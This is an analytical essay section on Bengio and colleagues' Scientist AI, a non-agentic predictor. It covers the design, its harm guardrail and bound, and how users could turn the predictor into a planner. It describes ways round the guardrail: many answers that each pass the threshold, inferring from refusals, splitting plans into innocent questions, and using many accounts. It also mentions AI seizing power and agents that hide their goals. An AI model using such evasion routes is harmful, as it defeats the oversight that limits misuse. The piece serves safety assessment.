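Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, extended the chess objection described earlier to a list of tasks that runs from beating a grandmaster, through founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer, to taking over the galaxy. Even if the argument is right about taking over the galaxy, that alone doesn't show whether it also applies to curing cancer. Another commenter suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and its entanglement with the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the threshold should be at one level of difficulty and not, for example, ten times higher. Nobody in the discussion had a way to locate it. Ngo hopes that the first AI able to do groundbreaking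 science will be much worse at seizing power than at science.

An assessor can check whether programmers can fully describe the actions a planner would search over. They can in chess, which is why chess programs stay within the game. A planner that can propose only legal moves can't propose blackmailing the opponent, whereas a language model asked how to win a match can.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have developed Scientist AI, a detailed design for an AI that predicts without acting. In the 2025 version, one component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Bengio and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, goals, and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals. It outputs only probabilities and keeps no memory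 between questions.

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could still turn the predictor into an agent. A surrounding program would repeatedly query it for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the new observations in the next query, so the system would replan as it went. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the actions, which are easy to add compared with the intelligence. They also warn that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because choosing plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

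The 2026 version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, puts any agency the system needs into a scaffold of ordinary code that people can inspect. The predictor learns from records that separate facts from claims. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the training data records only that the claim appeared there, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

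The paper proves a bound on the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind a safety check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because the harms it considers would require many coordinated errors, but nobody can yet calculate either number.

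This bound concerns danger that arises inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of agents built around one, and the paper states that its guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor in an agent.

### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm, H, if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer when:

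logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here logit P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold refuses to answer. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

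The user names a plan and asks whether it will work, which is the question a planner needs a predictor to answer. The system therefore relies on the guardrail to stop dangerous planning.

Answers that each pass such a test can together create a much larger risk. With α = 0.1, the scaffold could release 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The 2026 paper acknowledges the problem and suggests dividing a total risk allowance among the answers or keeping a running total. But dividing an allowance of 0.1 among 10,000 answers leaves 0.00001 for each, which is probably less than an approximate predictor could measure reliably.

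Refusals can also reveal information. If the system answers questions about hopeless recipes and refuses only those about promising ones, users can infer from a refusal which recipe to try. Refusing all questions about making toxins would prevent this, but would also block some legitimate research.

The guardrail can also check the actions of a separate AI agent. For this use, Bengio and colleagues want it to consider several readings of a safety rule and block any action that is too likely to break at least one plausible reading. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and that more research is needed to learn whether it would work against an agent that hides its goals.

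### Objections and answers

A predictor trained for accuracy might learn to steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. According to the 2026 paper, training does not reward such steering, because it uses a fixed set of data and never compares predictors by what happened after they were used. When several self-fulfilling answers are possible, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules.

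Another worry is the SmartVault problem, in which the predictor represents a fact that its answers don't reveal. Scientist AI has to support its more careful predictions with statements in ordinary language, and the predictor rates how likely each statement is to be true. According to the paper, this solves only part of the problem, because anything the predictor represents but can't express in words could stay hidden.

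Critics also expect a system that can't act to lose out to systems that can experiment and use tools. The reply is that the scaffold can search databases and run code while the predictor stays free of goals. The 2025 paper describes a separate generator that would propose the most informative experiments for people to run. These additions would give the system most of the parts of an agent, although in code that people can inspect. The 2026 paper doesn't cover the design of a full agent, so there is no evidence yet of how well one would compete. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions might make it stronger, but the safety argument would no longer apply.

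Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that access will have to be restricted to prevent misuse. They hope that a public version would need only two limits on queries. First, users could ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Second, another copy of the system would filter out forbidden or harmful questions.

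These limits would keep users from getting an expert's proposals out of the predictor. But a user who gets plans elsewhere can still ask the predictor a factual question about each one. How much that helps depends on how many plans the user has to ask about.

### How long the search would take

Suppose a user can make 10,000 queries a day, each query tests one complete plan, and the predictor is never wrong. A generator with success rate p needs 1/p queries on average to find a good plan. The last two columns show the same search at 1,000 queries a second and its cost at one cent per query.

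| Success rate per sample | At 10,000 queries a day | At 1,000 queries a second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 1 second | $10 |
| 1 in a million | 100 days | 17 minutes | $10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 270 years | 12 days | $10 million |

A user who wants a 95% chance of finding a working plan has to allow about three times the average search time. The same predictor lets a user find a working plan the same day if the generator succeeds once in a thousand tries, but is useless if it succeeds only once in a billion.

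Even a moderately good generator can make this difference. If a plan has ten steps, each with eight options of which only one is right, choosing at random succeeds about once in a billion tries, because 8^10 is 1.07 billion. A generator that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,024 tries.

Today's language models are often much better than random, but their success rates vary widely between fields. OpenAI's mathematics model made progress on about 9% of its open problems, while the models in Epoch AI's test couldn't match a recent training method designed by humans. A predictor could therefore make a capable planner in one field and a poor one in another.

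Whether the predictor can judge partial plans matters even more. If it could reliably tell whether the first few steps still allowed success, the ten-step plan would take at most 80 queries, or about 12 minutes. Scientist AI accepts any factual statement, which would include "some way of continuing from these three steps will succeed". But an honest answer may not help the user choose a step. For example, a predictor that knows nothing about the code to a six-digit lock will correctly give each possible first digit a 10% chance.

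As with verifiers, a better generator also makes the predictor's errors matter less. Suppose the predictor approves every good plan but also one bad plan in a million. A search through a billion plans from the random generator would then find about one good plan and 1,000 bad ones, and the user would have to try about 500 of them in the real world, on average, to find the one that works. A search through 1,000 plans from the one-in-a-thousand generator would also find one good plan on average, but the predictor would have only a 0.1% chance of approving a bad one.

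An assessor can't confirm by testing that the success rate p is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion draws without a success. A claim that the search is hopeless therefore has to rest on an argument about the problem, such as that a good hash function has no pattern. The claim can also become outdated, because a new language model can raise p a thousandfold while the predictor stays the same.

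### Questions for an assessor

1. **Which queries does the system allow?** Check whether a user can describe a plan and ask what would follow from it, including by splitting the plan across several innocent-looking questions. A system that forecasts only a fixed list of events, such as tomorrow's rainfall in each city, gives a planner much less to work with. For any system that does accept plans, run the earlier tests for confounding and missing information.

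2. **Which generators could the user bring?** Test the predictor together with the best language models and specialist programs available, on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and repeat the test when stronger generators come out. Note what kinds of plan each generator can express, since one restricted to chess moves or delivery routes can't propose anything else.

3. **How fast and how cheaply can the user make queries?** Count all the accounts one person could control. With 1,000 accounts at 10,000 queries a day each, a search through a billion plans takes 100 days instead of 270 years. A user who has a copy of the predictor can ignore both the rate limit and the guardrail, so for a downloadable model the only limits are the user's computers and budget.

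4. **Can the predictor score partial plans?** Take problems with known solutions and ask about the first few steps of good and bad plans. If the predictor can tell them apart, estimates based on complete plans are far too high. Intermediate goals that the user can check separately shorten the search in the same way.

5. **What feedback does the world give?** In the ten-step example, a user who could see whether each step had worked, and try again if it hadn't, would need at most 80 attempts and no predictor at all. Planning is much harder if the result appears only at the end or a mistake can't be undone, because the user then depends on long-range predictions that nobody has been able to correct along the way.
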